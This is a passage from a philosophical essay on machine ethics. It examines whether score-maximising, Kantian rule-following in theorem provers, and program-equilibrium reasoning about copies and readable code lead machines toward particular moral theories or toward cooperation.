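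Harsanyi derived something like utilitarianism from these conditions, but he needed more premises. In 1955 he considered an impartial observer who ranks outcomes for society. If the observer's preferences and everyone else's meet the conditions, and the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of everyone else's utilities. The premise that ties the observer to other people's preferences is a moral one, and a machine could meet all four conditions without accepting it.

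### A machine that counts its own lies

Suppose a machine scores each possible history by the total welfare in it, minus 100 if the machine itself has lied. It then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

| What a lie would do | Score if it lies | Score if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to welfare | 10 − 100 = −90 | 0 | Refuses to lie |
| Add 150 to welfare | 150 − 100 = 50 | 0 | Lies |
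| Stop two lies by others, each of which would cost 10 in welfare | −100 | −20 | Refuses to lie |

This machine maximises a number and meets all four conditions, yet it won't tell one lie to stop two, because only its own lies carry the penalty. If everyone's lies carried it, the scores in the last row would be −100 for lying and −220 for refusing, and the machine would lie. As scored here, the machine behaves like a moderate deontologist, who thinks we should keep moral rules until the stakes are high enough. It also handles risk sensibly. If a lie had only a 50% chance of adding 150 to welfare, lying would have an expected score of 75 − 100 = −25, and the machine would refuse.

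As it stands, the penalty applies only once, so it doesn't discourage any lie after the first. Subtracting 100 for each lie would fix this, but the machine would then lie today to stop itself from lying twice tomorrow. A designer who objects to that could penalise only a lie the machine is about to tell now.

No fixed penalty produces an absolute ban. If welfare never varied by more than 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 for lying would stop the machine from ever choosing an action that was certain to involve lying. But it would still take a 0.5% risk of lying to gain 10 in welfare, because the risk lowers its expected score by only about 5.

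An absolute ban, such as one on lying, breaks the continuity condition. Let A be a history in which the machine tells the truth and welfare is 10, B one in which it tells the truth and welfare is 0, and C one in which it lies and welfare is 0. The machine prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C that is as good as B. But if the ban is absolute, the machine rejects every such gamble, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of C, because B carries no risk of lying. No utility function can reproduce this, because if A has a higher utility than B by any amount, a small enough chance of C lowers the gamble's expected utility by less than that amount.

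*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes an infinite penalty for lying as roughly how one would restate an absolute ban on lying in consequentialist terms. But a 1% chance of an infinite loss is then as bad as a 99% chance, so the machine has no reason to prefer the safer option.

A simpler method is for the machine to choose the option that gives it the lowest probability of lying, and to compare expected welfare only to break ties. This meets the other three conditions, takes a few lines of code and needs hardly more computing than a single score. The drawback is that ties would be rare in practice, so the machine might let a city burn to cut its chance of lying from one in a billion to one in two billion. That is a good reason to doubt absolute bans when outcomes are uncertain, but it doesn't affect whether a computer can follow them.

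### Consequentializing and its limits

Philosophers call this kind of rewriting "consequentializing". In 1993, James Dreier gave a simple recipe for it, which is to count whatever features of an act matter in a moral theory as part of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, its consequentialist version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. For an absolute ban, Dreier gives broken promises a negative weight that takes priority over everything else, which is the ranking in order just described.

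The recipe needs an addition when one person could break a promise to stop others from breaking theirs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking one each. Two broken promises are worse than one, but according to common sense, Abe should keep his. The usual solution gives each agent its own ranking of outcomes, in which its own broken promises count as worse than other people's. Douglas Portmore defends this by basing the ranking on what the agent ought to prefer. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his. Portmore wants to keep what he finds compelling in consequentialism while avoiding utilitarianism's least popular verdicts.

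Dreier instead thinks that if every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts, the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant. We could also do the reverse and "Kantianize" utilitarianism by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. A machine that maximised pleasure would then count as Kantian.

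Consequentializing poses a dilemma for the claim that maximising makes a machine a consequentialist. If "consequentialist" covers every agent that ranks histories, the machine with the lying penalty qualifies, but we can predict almost nothing about its behaviour from the label. We could predict a lot from a narrower definition that covers only agents that promote everyone's welfare impartially, but a machine can maximise without meeting that definition.

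A score also leaves out the reasons behind it. W. D. Ross, whose duties the Andersons later turned to, argued that if breaking a promise is bad, this is only because it is wrong. A consequentialist would say it is wrong because its results are bad. The penalty of 100 fits either explanation, and would also fit a company's wish to avoid lawsuits. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory purely so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when the facts are uncertain. An engineer could do the same without believing that only outcomes matter.

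Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories cannot be recast as consequentialist. He counts a theory as consequentialist if the right acts are always those that lead to the best available world, according to a single complete ranking of worlds. He proves that a theory meets this definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance.

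Agent neutrality means that any two agents choosing between the same worlds should make the same choice. Brown's example of a theory that fails this test forbids you to kill an innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. The machine that penalises its own lies also fails. Suppose two copies of it must each choose between a world in which the first copy lies and one in which the second does, with equal welfare in both. Each copy will choose the world in which the other one lies. So the machine maximises a number but is not a consequentialist by Brown's definition. However, Howard argues against Brown in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that a consequentialist can value outcomes neutrally and still accept limits on what each agent may do.

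The condition about dilemmas rules out cases where every option is wrong. A maximiser with a finite list of options always has at least one that is best, but a theory with several absolute prohibitions may forbid them all. In the fire example, Limarga and colleagues' stricter Harm Avoidance principle returns an empty list when injured staff and a damaged building count as equal harms. They class the principle as consequentialist, but it fails Brown's test. Some philosophers have tried to allow dilemmas by using a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such a ranking isn't transitive, so no utility function can represent it.

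Dominance is easiest to see in a theory that accepts anything good enough. Suppose an act is right if it achieves at least 80% of the best available total welfare. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the cut-off drops to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right. The option worth 100 is available and right both times, so no single ranking of the worlds can explain both verdicts.

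Brown's limits apply to moral theories and don't stop anyone from building a machine that follows one of these theories. A programmer could code the 80% rule in one line. The machine could even follow the rule by maximising a number, if every acceptable option on the current list scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Brown rejects rankings that change with the list of options, partly because more than one of them would fit the same verdicts, but an engineer could use any ranking that fits.

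### Two ways of learning from reward

Reinforcement learning has two main kinds, which can lead to different moral verdicts, but Roff treats it as one kind of reasoning. In 2013 two psychologists used the difference to explain why people sometimes judge by outcomes and sometimes condemn the act itself.

A model-free learner stores a value for each act in each situation. After acting, it moves that value part of the way toward the reward it received. In an example from Cushman (2013), a learner with a stored value of 1.3 receives a reward of 2.0 and raises the value to 1.5. An act also gains value if it leads to a situation where a valuable act is available, so value spreads backward along a chain of acts. To choose, the learner looks up the values of the available acts without predicting what will happen.

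A simulation-based, or model-based, learner predicts what each course of action would lead to and picks the one with the best results. This takes far more computation than relying on stored values, but it lets the learner adjust immediately when circumstances change. Rats seem to learn in both ways. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes press it even when it has just eaten its fill. A simulation-based learner would foresee that pressing only brings food it doesn't want, but a stored-value learner still assigns a high value to pressing the lever.

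In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path, killing him. A simulation-based learner that scores each death as −1 predicts −1 for pushing and −5 for standing still, so it pushes. A stored-value learner relies on how its past actions turned out and doesn't look ahead. If its earlier pushes led to tears and scolding, pushing a person might carry a value of −5, while standing still carries 0, so it doesn't push. In the better-known version, flipping a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. The simulation-based learner again chooses one death over five. The stored-value learner has had no bad results from flipping switches, so it has no learned reason to avoid flipping this one.

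Different values or a different history of rewards can reverse these verdicts. If the simulation-based learner counts the man beside it as six people, pushing scores −6, so it stands still. It would also refuse to push if it subtracted 100 for any killing it did itself. Cushman acknowledges that such a system might be indifferent to other people's lives, or might care more about its reputation or the law. A stored-value learner could come to favour pushing if it had usually earned reward by pushing people out of the way of traffic.

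Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a reflex that makes us hold back from acts with frightening prospects. In her account, each system in effect scores an act, and a formula turns the total into a probability of acting. With invented numbers, simulation might give pushing the man +4 for the net four lives saved, stored value −4 and the reflex −2. Under a common version of the formula, the total of −2 gives about a 12% chance of pushing. If flipping a switch would drop the man through a trapdoor instead, the scores might be +4, 0 and −1, and the total of +3 would give about a 95% chance of acting. People do approve of the trapdoor much more often than the push, even though the outcomes are identical.

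Crockett also explains why people judge it worse to use a death as a means than to cause one as a side effect. She suggests that we tend to stop following a line of thought when it reaches something horrible. In a simple scoring, the five lives saved count as +5 and the death as −1. When the trolley goes onto a side track, the death lies on a separate branch, so cutting that branch leaves the +5. With the trapdoor, the man's death saves the five, so cutting the branch at his death also loses the +5 and leaves nothing in favour of acting. If this is right, an agent that simulates outcomes can still reach a typically deontological verdict because it stops its search early. Cushman offers another explanation, that harming someone as a means requires us to adopt the harm as a goal, which has usually turned out badly for us. He attributes about half of the difference between the push and switch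 cases to this distinction between means and side effects.

Evidence from humans supports at least part of this picture. A great majority of people approve of flipping the switch, but few approve of pushing. In one experiment that Cushman describes, people performed pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched the same acts or made similar harmless movements. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so the aversion was presumably to the act itself. In another study, people rated how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about seeing a football player break a leg. Aversion to harmful acts strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person to save more, even when the tests were two years apart, while aversion to harmful outcomes predicted it weakly or not at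 all.

Evidence from the brain also supports the theory that two processes compete, but it is less specific because it would fit the older contrast between emotion and reasoning too. People with damage to a region thought to bring emotion into decisions are less likely to object to pushing, and people with raised serotonin are more likely to object.

Ayars (2016) raises two good objections to the learning account. We find many acts unpleasant without thinking them wrong, so moral judgment must involve something more than stored value. The account also predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments, and there is little evidence that they do. Crockett herself warns that the resemblance between stored value and deontology, and between simulation and consequentialism, is only superficial.

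Both kinds of learner try to maximise reward, but two machines with the same reward function and the same experience could still behave differently, with one pushing the man and the other refusing. Computation shapes moral behaviour in this case, though the effect is strongest in unfamiliar situations and can disappear with practice. Suppose the stored-value learner rehearsed the footbridge case, receiving a reward of 4 for each push and moving its stored value a fifth of the way toward 4 each time. The value of pushing would rise from −5 to −3.2, −1.8, −0.6 and then 0.3. After four pushes the learner would prefer to push, whereas a deontologist would still think pushing was wrong after the same practice.

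## Does reasoning by rules make a machine a Kantian?

Computers follow rules at least as naturally as they maximise scores, and some writers think this brings them closer to Kant than to Bentham. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, judged an act by its maxim, the principle the agent acts on, such as "I will make a false promise to get money". His Formula of Universal Law permits an act only if the agent can will that everyone act on its maxim. The false-promise maxim fails because nobody would lend money on a promise if everyone made false ones.

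This looks like a test that a program could run, because it contains no list of good and bad acts and only checks whether a maxim conflicts with its own universal version. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Powers considered three ways to program it. In the simplest, the machine deduces what to do from the facts and checks for consistency. The second uses nonmonotonic logic, which lets a reasoner withdraw a conclusion given new information. The third resembles belief revision, where a reasoner adjusts its existing beliefs to fit a new one.

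A bare consistency check is probably not enough. McDonald (2022) reports in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* that Powers noticed Kant himself relies on extra principles. Kant's argument against suicide out of self-love, for example, assumes that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Such principles have exceptions (even Kant might allow people to sacrifice themselves to save those they love), so they are hard to state in a logic where one counterexample refutes a rule. Powers also pointed out that the test, understood as a constraint, gives a machine only prohibitions.

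Powers was asking what engineers could program. A machine that could run Kant's test would not necessarily arrive at the test by itself.

### Can an autonomous machine be unethical?

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim (2019) claim that a truly autonomous machine cannot be unethical. People usually call a machine autonomous if it works without human control. Hooker and Kim call this independence, and reserve "autonomous" for agents that act for reasons. A mosquito's bite isn't an act in this sense, because it has only a biological explanation. A hiccup isn't an act either, but holding your breath to stop one is, because you could explain that hiccups are annoying and that you have heard this helps.

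Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To act, and not merely behave, is to do something for reasons that could explain it.
2. Acting for reasons means adopting an if-then plan: if these conditions hold, do this.
3. Reasons don't depend on who has them. If they justify an act for one agent, they justify it for every agent they apply to.
4. An agent that adopts a plan therefore adopts it for everyone.
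5. If the agent's reasons would stop applying once everyone followed the plan, the plan is incoherent and can't explain the act.
6. Therefore, a machine that truly acts never follows such a plan.

This gives them their generalisation principle. An agent must be rational in believing that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting in the same way. In their 2018 paper, Hooker and Kim write this in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity:

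◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

Here a is the agent, C(a) means that the plan's conditions hold for a, and A(a) means that a performs the act. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∀x means "for every agent x". C(x) ⇒ A(x) means that x takes the conditions as sufficient reason for the act. P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ means that a can rationally believe it. The whole formula means that a can rationally believe it is physically possible to perform the act, for these reasons, in a world where everyone has adopted the plan.

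In their example, a customer wants a new watch and can get away with stealing one, so he steals it. If everyone adopted this plan, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system. The customer could no longer get away with it, so one of his two conditions for stealing would be false, and the plan would fail.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. The thief can accept that anyone in his position would have just as good a reason to steal without deciding that everyone should. Suppose someone shops late on Tuesdays because the shop is quiet then. If everyone who wanted a quiet shop came at that time, it would be crowded, so this plan fails in the same way as the theft. But the shopper's reason is coherent, because it depends on what other people will actually do, and shopping then isn't wrong. The shopper has to worry about everyone doing the same only if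 they are likely to, as exact copies of a machine might be.

The conclusion is also weaker than it seems. Hooker and Kim define action so that behaviour with incoherent reasons doesn't count. A robot that stole a watch would only be behaving, like the mosquito, but the owner would still have lost the watch. They accept that independent machines can be dangerous, and they want designers to make such machines autonomous as well. On their view, the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour and not a reason for it, so an autonomous robot would also have to generate reasons and test them. Their advice therefore assumes that following rules isn't enough to make a machine ethical.

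### Kant in a theorem prover

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Lavanya Singh (2022) encoded Kant's test in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and can find some automatically. She added about 100 lines to an existing library for a logic of obligation, which can express statements like "A is obligatory in circumstances B".

Singh's maxims have three parts: the circumstances, the act and the goal. In one example, a person who is short of cash (the circumstances) falsely promises to repay a loan (the act) to get easy money (the goal). A person wills a maxim by performing the act whenever the circumstances hold. A maxim is effective if the person achieves the goal by willing the maxim and not otherwise. Singh then added Kant's principle as an axiom, which prohibits any well-formed maxim that stops being effective when everyone wills it.

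The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that a maxim fails when universal adoption would defeat its purpose. An older reading of Kant prohibits only maxims that would become impossible to act on, so it doesn't rule out violence. If every mother killed her crying children to get some sleep, killing would still be possible. On Korsgaard's reading the maxim fails, because a mother has to be alive to sleep, and her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

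Before adding Kant's principle as an axiom, Singh used a tool to search for counterexamples to it, and the tool found one with a single person and a single possible world. The principle therefore doesn't follow from the logic of obligation she started with. A machine could reason without error in that logic and never accept Kant's test. After she added the axiom, the tool found a model of the new logic, which showed that it was consistent. This holds only if the principle excludes badly formed maxims, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

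Isabelle then proved that lying is wrong. Singh had defined a lie as a falsehood told deliberately, for a goal that requires someone to believe it, and had assumed that nobody believes a statement if everyone utters it falsely. Isabelle also proved that joking is permissible, since the goal of a joke doesn't require anyone to believe it.

The next case was an old problem for Kant, in which a murderer comes to your door and asks where his intended victim is. Korsgaard argued that you may lie to him, because he must be hiding his intentions and so is a liar too. Singh supplied Korsgaard's assumptions, and Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible. But the proof didn't follow Korsgaard's argument. According to a comment in the code, it didn't use the common-sense assumptions, because they were too weak to generate a prohibition.

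Hooker and Kim permit a similar lie on other grounds. In their example, employees in an Amsterdam office building told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. The employees wanted to avoid tipping off the police, and would have succeeded even if everyone lied in such cases and the police believed nobody. Korsgaard, however, thinks you should refuse to answer a murderer who is open about his intentions, which seems to rule out lying to police who were open about theirs. So two machines could both run a version of Kant's test and disagree about this case.

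Singh also wrote eight tests of how well a system matches Kantian ethics, such as whether its obligations ever contradict each other. Her system passed all eight, the original logic passed none, and Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two. She checked her system against these tests while developing it, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

Singh chose Kantian ethics because she thinks it is more natural to automate than its rivals. A consequentialist machine needs information about the world before and after an act, and it must compute more as the number of people affected grows. A machine based on virtue ethics would need a list of virtues, which philosophers dispute, and some way to represent a person's character. Kant's test examines only the maxim, whose length doesn't depend on how many people the act affects.

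This comparison leaves out much of the work of testing a maxim. The machine has to predict what would happen if everyone acted on it, in a world that nobody has observed. Hooker and Kim acknowledge that an autonomous ambulance would need to work out whether drivers would ignore sirens if every ambulance misused them. Singh avoided this problem by entering the answer herself, as an assumption about trust, much as JEREMY's users entered how much pleasure each person would feel. Both theories look easy when a person supplies these inputs. Oesterheld thought utilitarianism was the easier theory to formalise.

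### A false promise, step by step

Taylor Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, works through the false promise in more detail. Karli wants money to travel, and considers promising to repay her friend Jan without intending to. The proof uses three background facts:

- Someone else also wants money to travel.
- A promise to repay gets a person the money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes them falsely.

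The proof then looks for a contradiction in what Karli wills:

1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone.
2. Someone else wants money to travel, so that person makes a false promise.
3. Lenders therefore don't believe promises to repay.
4. Karli's promise would not get her the money.
5. But in acting on her maxim, Karli takes her promise to be a way of getting the money.
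6. She therefore wills both that her promise works and that it doesn't, so her maxim is impermissible.

The third background fact is too strong. If one false promise stopped lenders believing anyone, Karli's own promise would defeat itself, and she would not need to imagine anyone copying her. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional defaults, and plans to add ways of expressing "most" and "few". We can repair the example by supposing that lenders trust these promises as long as at least 90% of them are honest. If 1,000 people ask for travel money each year and all of them lie, lenders will stop believing them. Karli's maxim still fails, but now because everyone else lies too.

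Suppose Karli adds a detail: "If I need money to travel and I was born on 29 February, I will make a false promise to repay." About one person in 1,461 has that birthday, so we expect about one of the 1,000 borrowers to lie. Lenders would still trust borrowers, so Karli would get her money. The new maxim passes, although she makes Jan the same false promise.

Olson blocks some tricks of this kind. The logic replaces names with variables when it turns a maxim into a universal law, so Karli can't make an exception for people called Karli. Olson also leaves circumstances out of maxims. But the description of the act can still include such details. Karli could also describe murdering Jan as destroying a collection of cells, which is true and might pass the test. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

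Hooker and Kim reply that a plan must be as general as possible while still describing the agent's real reasoning. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. If his plan covered only such appointments, it would apply too rarely to matter. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that being on time is important. A plan based on that reason fails, because the city would crack down if every driver followed it. Likewise, Karli would tell the same lie if she had been born on 1 March, so her birthday isn't part of her reason.

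This answer works well against people who make excuses, but it is less effective against a machine, because a programmer can make the odd detail part of how the machine decides. A machine that deceived only lenders born on 29 February would keep its word to everyone else, so the narrow plan would describe it accurately. Hooker and Kim could object that a birthday doesn't justify lying, but they say an agent's reasons need only be coherent, not good, so they would need a further standard to exclude this reason.

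An innocent act can also fail Kant's test if its maxim is badly described. Singh discusses a man whose maxim is that, as a man, he will marry another man to share his life. Critics of Kant worry that this maxim fails because sexual reproduction would end if all men followed it. Kantians often answer that the man's real maxim is to marry the man he loves, which passes. To recognize this, a machine would have to know that people generally marry for love. Singh suggests that future systems could learn how to form maxims or use rules of thumb about which circumstances matter morally. The machine's judgments would then depend on what people had taught it to treat as relevant.

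### Executing a rule and endorsing it

Even a machine that always applied the test correctly might not be a Kantian. In Kant's view, a moral agent starts from a maxim of her own, often based on something she wants, and acts on it only if it could be a law for everyone. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) argue in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* that Powers and others overlook this when they propose to program the categorical imperative into machines. On Chakraborty and Bhuyan's reading, moral reasoning involves a conflict between inclination and law, and a machine isn't a Kantian agent simply because it has no inclinations.

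In *Autonomous Reboot*, White discusses a dilemma that Ryan Tonkens posed in 2009. A machine that can't help following its programmed rules is governed by something outside its own reason, so it isn't autonomous in Kant's sense. If engineers built an autonomous machine, it would have to be free to act wrongly, and creating it for our purposes would treat it merely as a means, which Kant forbids. White agrees that a machine bound by programmed rules is not a Kantian agent, but argues that another kind of machine could be one and that people would owe it rights like their own.

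Hooker and Kim would require an autonomous machine to make its own plans, follow them, and give coherent reasons for each. They don't think it needs feelings or sympathy. The machine would still get its standard of coherence from its makers, but people also get many of their standards from parents and teachers. Keeping a rule after examining the case against it would be a better sign that the machine endorsed it. Isabelle can't do this with Singh's axiom. If Singh deleted the axiom, the program would go on proving theorems without it.

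Powers was less demanding. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (reprinted in the Andersons' 2011 collection), he writes that it would not count against a machine to achieve only a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, since many people may do no better. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop machines from making false promises. But if a programmer wrote the imitation, we can learn about the programmer's ethics from it, but not where the machine's own reasoning would lead.

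### Selfish rules also run

A program can follow rules that no Kantian would accept. For example, a computer can execute the if-then rule "If a lie will raise the score, lie" without fault. A program can also run with contradictory rules. If one rule tells it to keep every promise and another tells it to break any promise that costs money, it can apply whichever comes first in the list. Hooker and Kim could answer that such a program isn't acting for reasons. That would protect their claim about autonomous machines, but it would also mean that following rules isn't enough to make a machine autonomous.

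Some selfish plans even pass Hooker and Kim's test. McDonald gives the example of a plan to ignore others in need. A society of egoists would be awful, but it is possible, and an egoist could carry out his plan in it. Kant accepted that such a world could exist, but denied that anyone could rationally will it. Their formula requires only that the agent could carry out the plan in that world, so it leaves out Kant's objection.

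Olson tries to capture the objection with a maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure. The proof assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help. If everyone followed the maxim, nobody would help Karli and she would not be alive. But she has to be alive to will anything, so the maxim contradicts itself, and Karli has a duty to help someone at some point.

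This proof depends on facts about people. Olson defends the assumption about help by pointing out that infants need feeding and sick people need doctors. A robot that could power and repair itself might not need anyone, and the proof would then fail. Olson also proves that Karli must not murder a rival for a job. If everyone did this, someone would murder her too, and she couldn't keep the job. A robot that nobody could destroy would avoid this contradiction. Such a robot could apply Kant's test exactly and still have fewer duties than a person.

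McDonald would put more weight on Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means and so would protect people from the self-sufficient robot. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) have already implemented a version of it in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, though their aim was to contribute to machine ethics, not to interpret Kant correctly. McDonald doubts that machines can recognise what makes someone a person or what counts as using them merely as a means. This doubt has less force than it did in 2022, because language models can now discuss such cases fluently, but philosophers still disagree about who is a person.

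### Easy to encode, or likely to be adopted?

Rules can also express utilitarianism, and Hooker and Kim include a utilitarian principle in their system. It requires an agent to choose, from the acts that pass their other tests, one that it can rationally believe creates at least as much utility as any alternative. An engineer could drop the other tests and keep only the rule "If an act is expected to produce the most welfare, do it." This rule has the if-then form, and everyone could follow it without defeating its purpose. A machine that reasons by rules could therefore be a utilitarian.

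In the same 2018 paper, Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent and ask which rules a person may ethically put into a machine. Their principle could help answer that question even if no machine would adopt it on its own. Engineers may also choose Kantian rules because they are easy to inspect, since a machine can explain an act by citing the plan behind it. Kantian machines could then become common, but only because engineers preferred them. To predict that machines would reason their way to Kantian ethics, Hooker and Kim would have to show that rejecting the principle is a mistake in reasoning, whatever goals the machine starts with. The Tuesday shopper's plan violates the principle, but it is hard to see what mistake in reasoning the shopper has made.

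## Do copying and readable code push machines toward cooperation?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think even selfish machines could come to cooperate, much as a moral person would, because machines can be exact copies of one another and can read each other's code.

They usually test the idea on the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to let the other use their spare disk space. Sharing counts as cooperating and refusing counts as defecting. Suppose the scores are as follows:

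| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for B. Two players who care only about their own scores and choose independently will therefore get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 by cooperating.

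### Superrationality

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players who know they think alike should cooperate in this game, an idea he called superrationality. If A and B are sure to choose alike, the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, so each should cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this reasoning to the 1960s and quotes a comparison with two good students who, given the same sum, must reach the same answer.

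Hofstadter tried the game on 20 of his friends, and 14 defected. People can rarely be sure that someone else will reason exactly as they do. But two copies of a program that uses no randomness must give the same output for the same input, so the argument is much stronger for machines. The argument resembles Kant's universalisation test, except that the only criterion is the machine's own benefit.

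Even exact copies might defect. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. A's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so A should defect, because defecting scores more whatever the copy does. Under evidential decision theory, A should treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, which favours cooperating. Philosophers who agree on all the facts about copying still disagree about which theory is right.

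An evidential reasoner can have reason to cooperate even with an imperfect copy. If p is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, the expected score is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, for defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models reason this way. They had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. At 100% similarity, six of the nine always cooperated, and all six had switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70%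 of the time at 80% similarity, but fell back to zero at higher similarity.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning, while concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high similarity scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls.

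This is good evidence that information about similarity can make some models cooperate, because the researchers changed that information and kept the model the same. It's weaker evidence that machines would arrive at superrationality by themselves, since these models' training data probably included writing about it.

### Cooperate only if your code equals mine

The philosopher Peter Danielson did not assume that players think alike. In his book *Artificial Morality* (1992), he ran tournaments between simple programs that could check each other's principles before choosing. A conditional cooperator cooperated with any program that would cooperate with it. Danielson preferred the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperated only with programs whose cooperation depended on its own and exploited those that would cooperate regardless. He wanted to show that a self-interested agent could gain by accepting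 a moral limit on how it pursued its interests.

Tennenholtz found a simple program that has this effect: "If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Suppose A and B both submit it. The texts match, so they get 3 each. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 3. The same is true for A, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

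A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because B's choice of program affects what A's program does. A also doesn't need to trust B, because A can see B's commitment in the code that will run.

The agreement is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program would make the two defect, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

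Mutual defection also remains stable. If A submits a program that always defects, B can't get more than 1 with any program, so B has no reason to submit a different one. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Stable agreements can be unfair

The same method can enforce very unequal terms. Suppose A and B both submit this program: "If our texts match, A defects with probability q and B always cooperates. If they don't match, defect." A gets 5 when it defects and 3 when it cooperates, so its expected score is 3 + 2q. B gets 0 when A defects and 3 when A cooperates, so its expected score is 3 − 3q.

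| A's chance of defecting | A's expected score | B's expected score | Can B gain by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 1/3 | 3.67 | 2 | No |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 1 | No |
| 3/4 | 4.5 | 0.75 | Yes |

B can always get 1 by defecting, so it will accept any terms that leave it at least 1. A can therefore defect up to two thirds of the time. At exactly two thirds, B neither gains nor loses by leaving. At 65%, B gets 1.05, so leaving would make it slightly worse off. A can't gain by leaving either, since B's program would then defect and A would get at most 1.

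Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result. A program equilibrium can produce any expected scores that the players' strategies could achieve, as long as each player gets at least as much as it would if the others did their best to keep its score down. In our game, that minimum is 1, so the theorem allows both 3 each and an unequal split of 4.33 and 1, even though the unequal split has a lower total (5.33 instead of 6). Which terms the players settle on would depend on something else, such as their bargaining power or a shared sense of fairness.

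### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate without having identical code. Their simplest one, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

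It's harder to see what two FairBots would do, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, determines which outcome occurs. In plain words, a system of axioms that can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself.

Here the claim is that both FairBots cooperate. If the claim has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the claim true. Anyone who reads their code can prove this if-then statement. Löb's theorem then implies that the claim has a proof, so both cooperate.

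The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The axioms can then also prove that S has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
3. S, together with the fact that S has a proof, implies that both FairBots cooperate. So there is a proof that they cooperate.
4. If there is a proof that they cooperate, their code makes them cooperate.
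5. So if S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But this is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S.
6. By step 3, there is therefore a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each finds it and cooperates.

The result depends on which default the programmer chose. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it will defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

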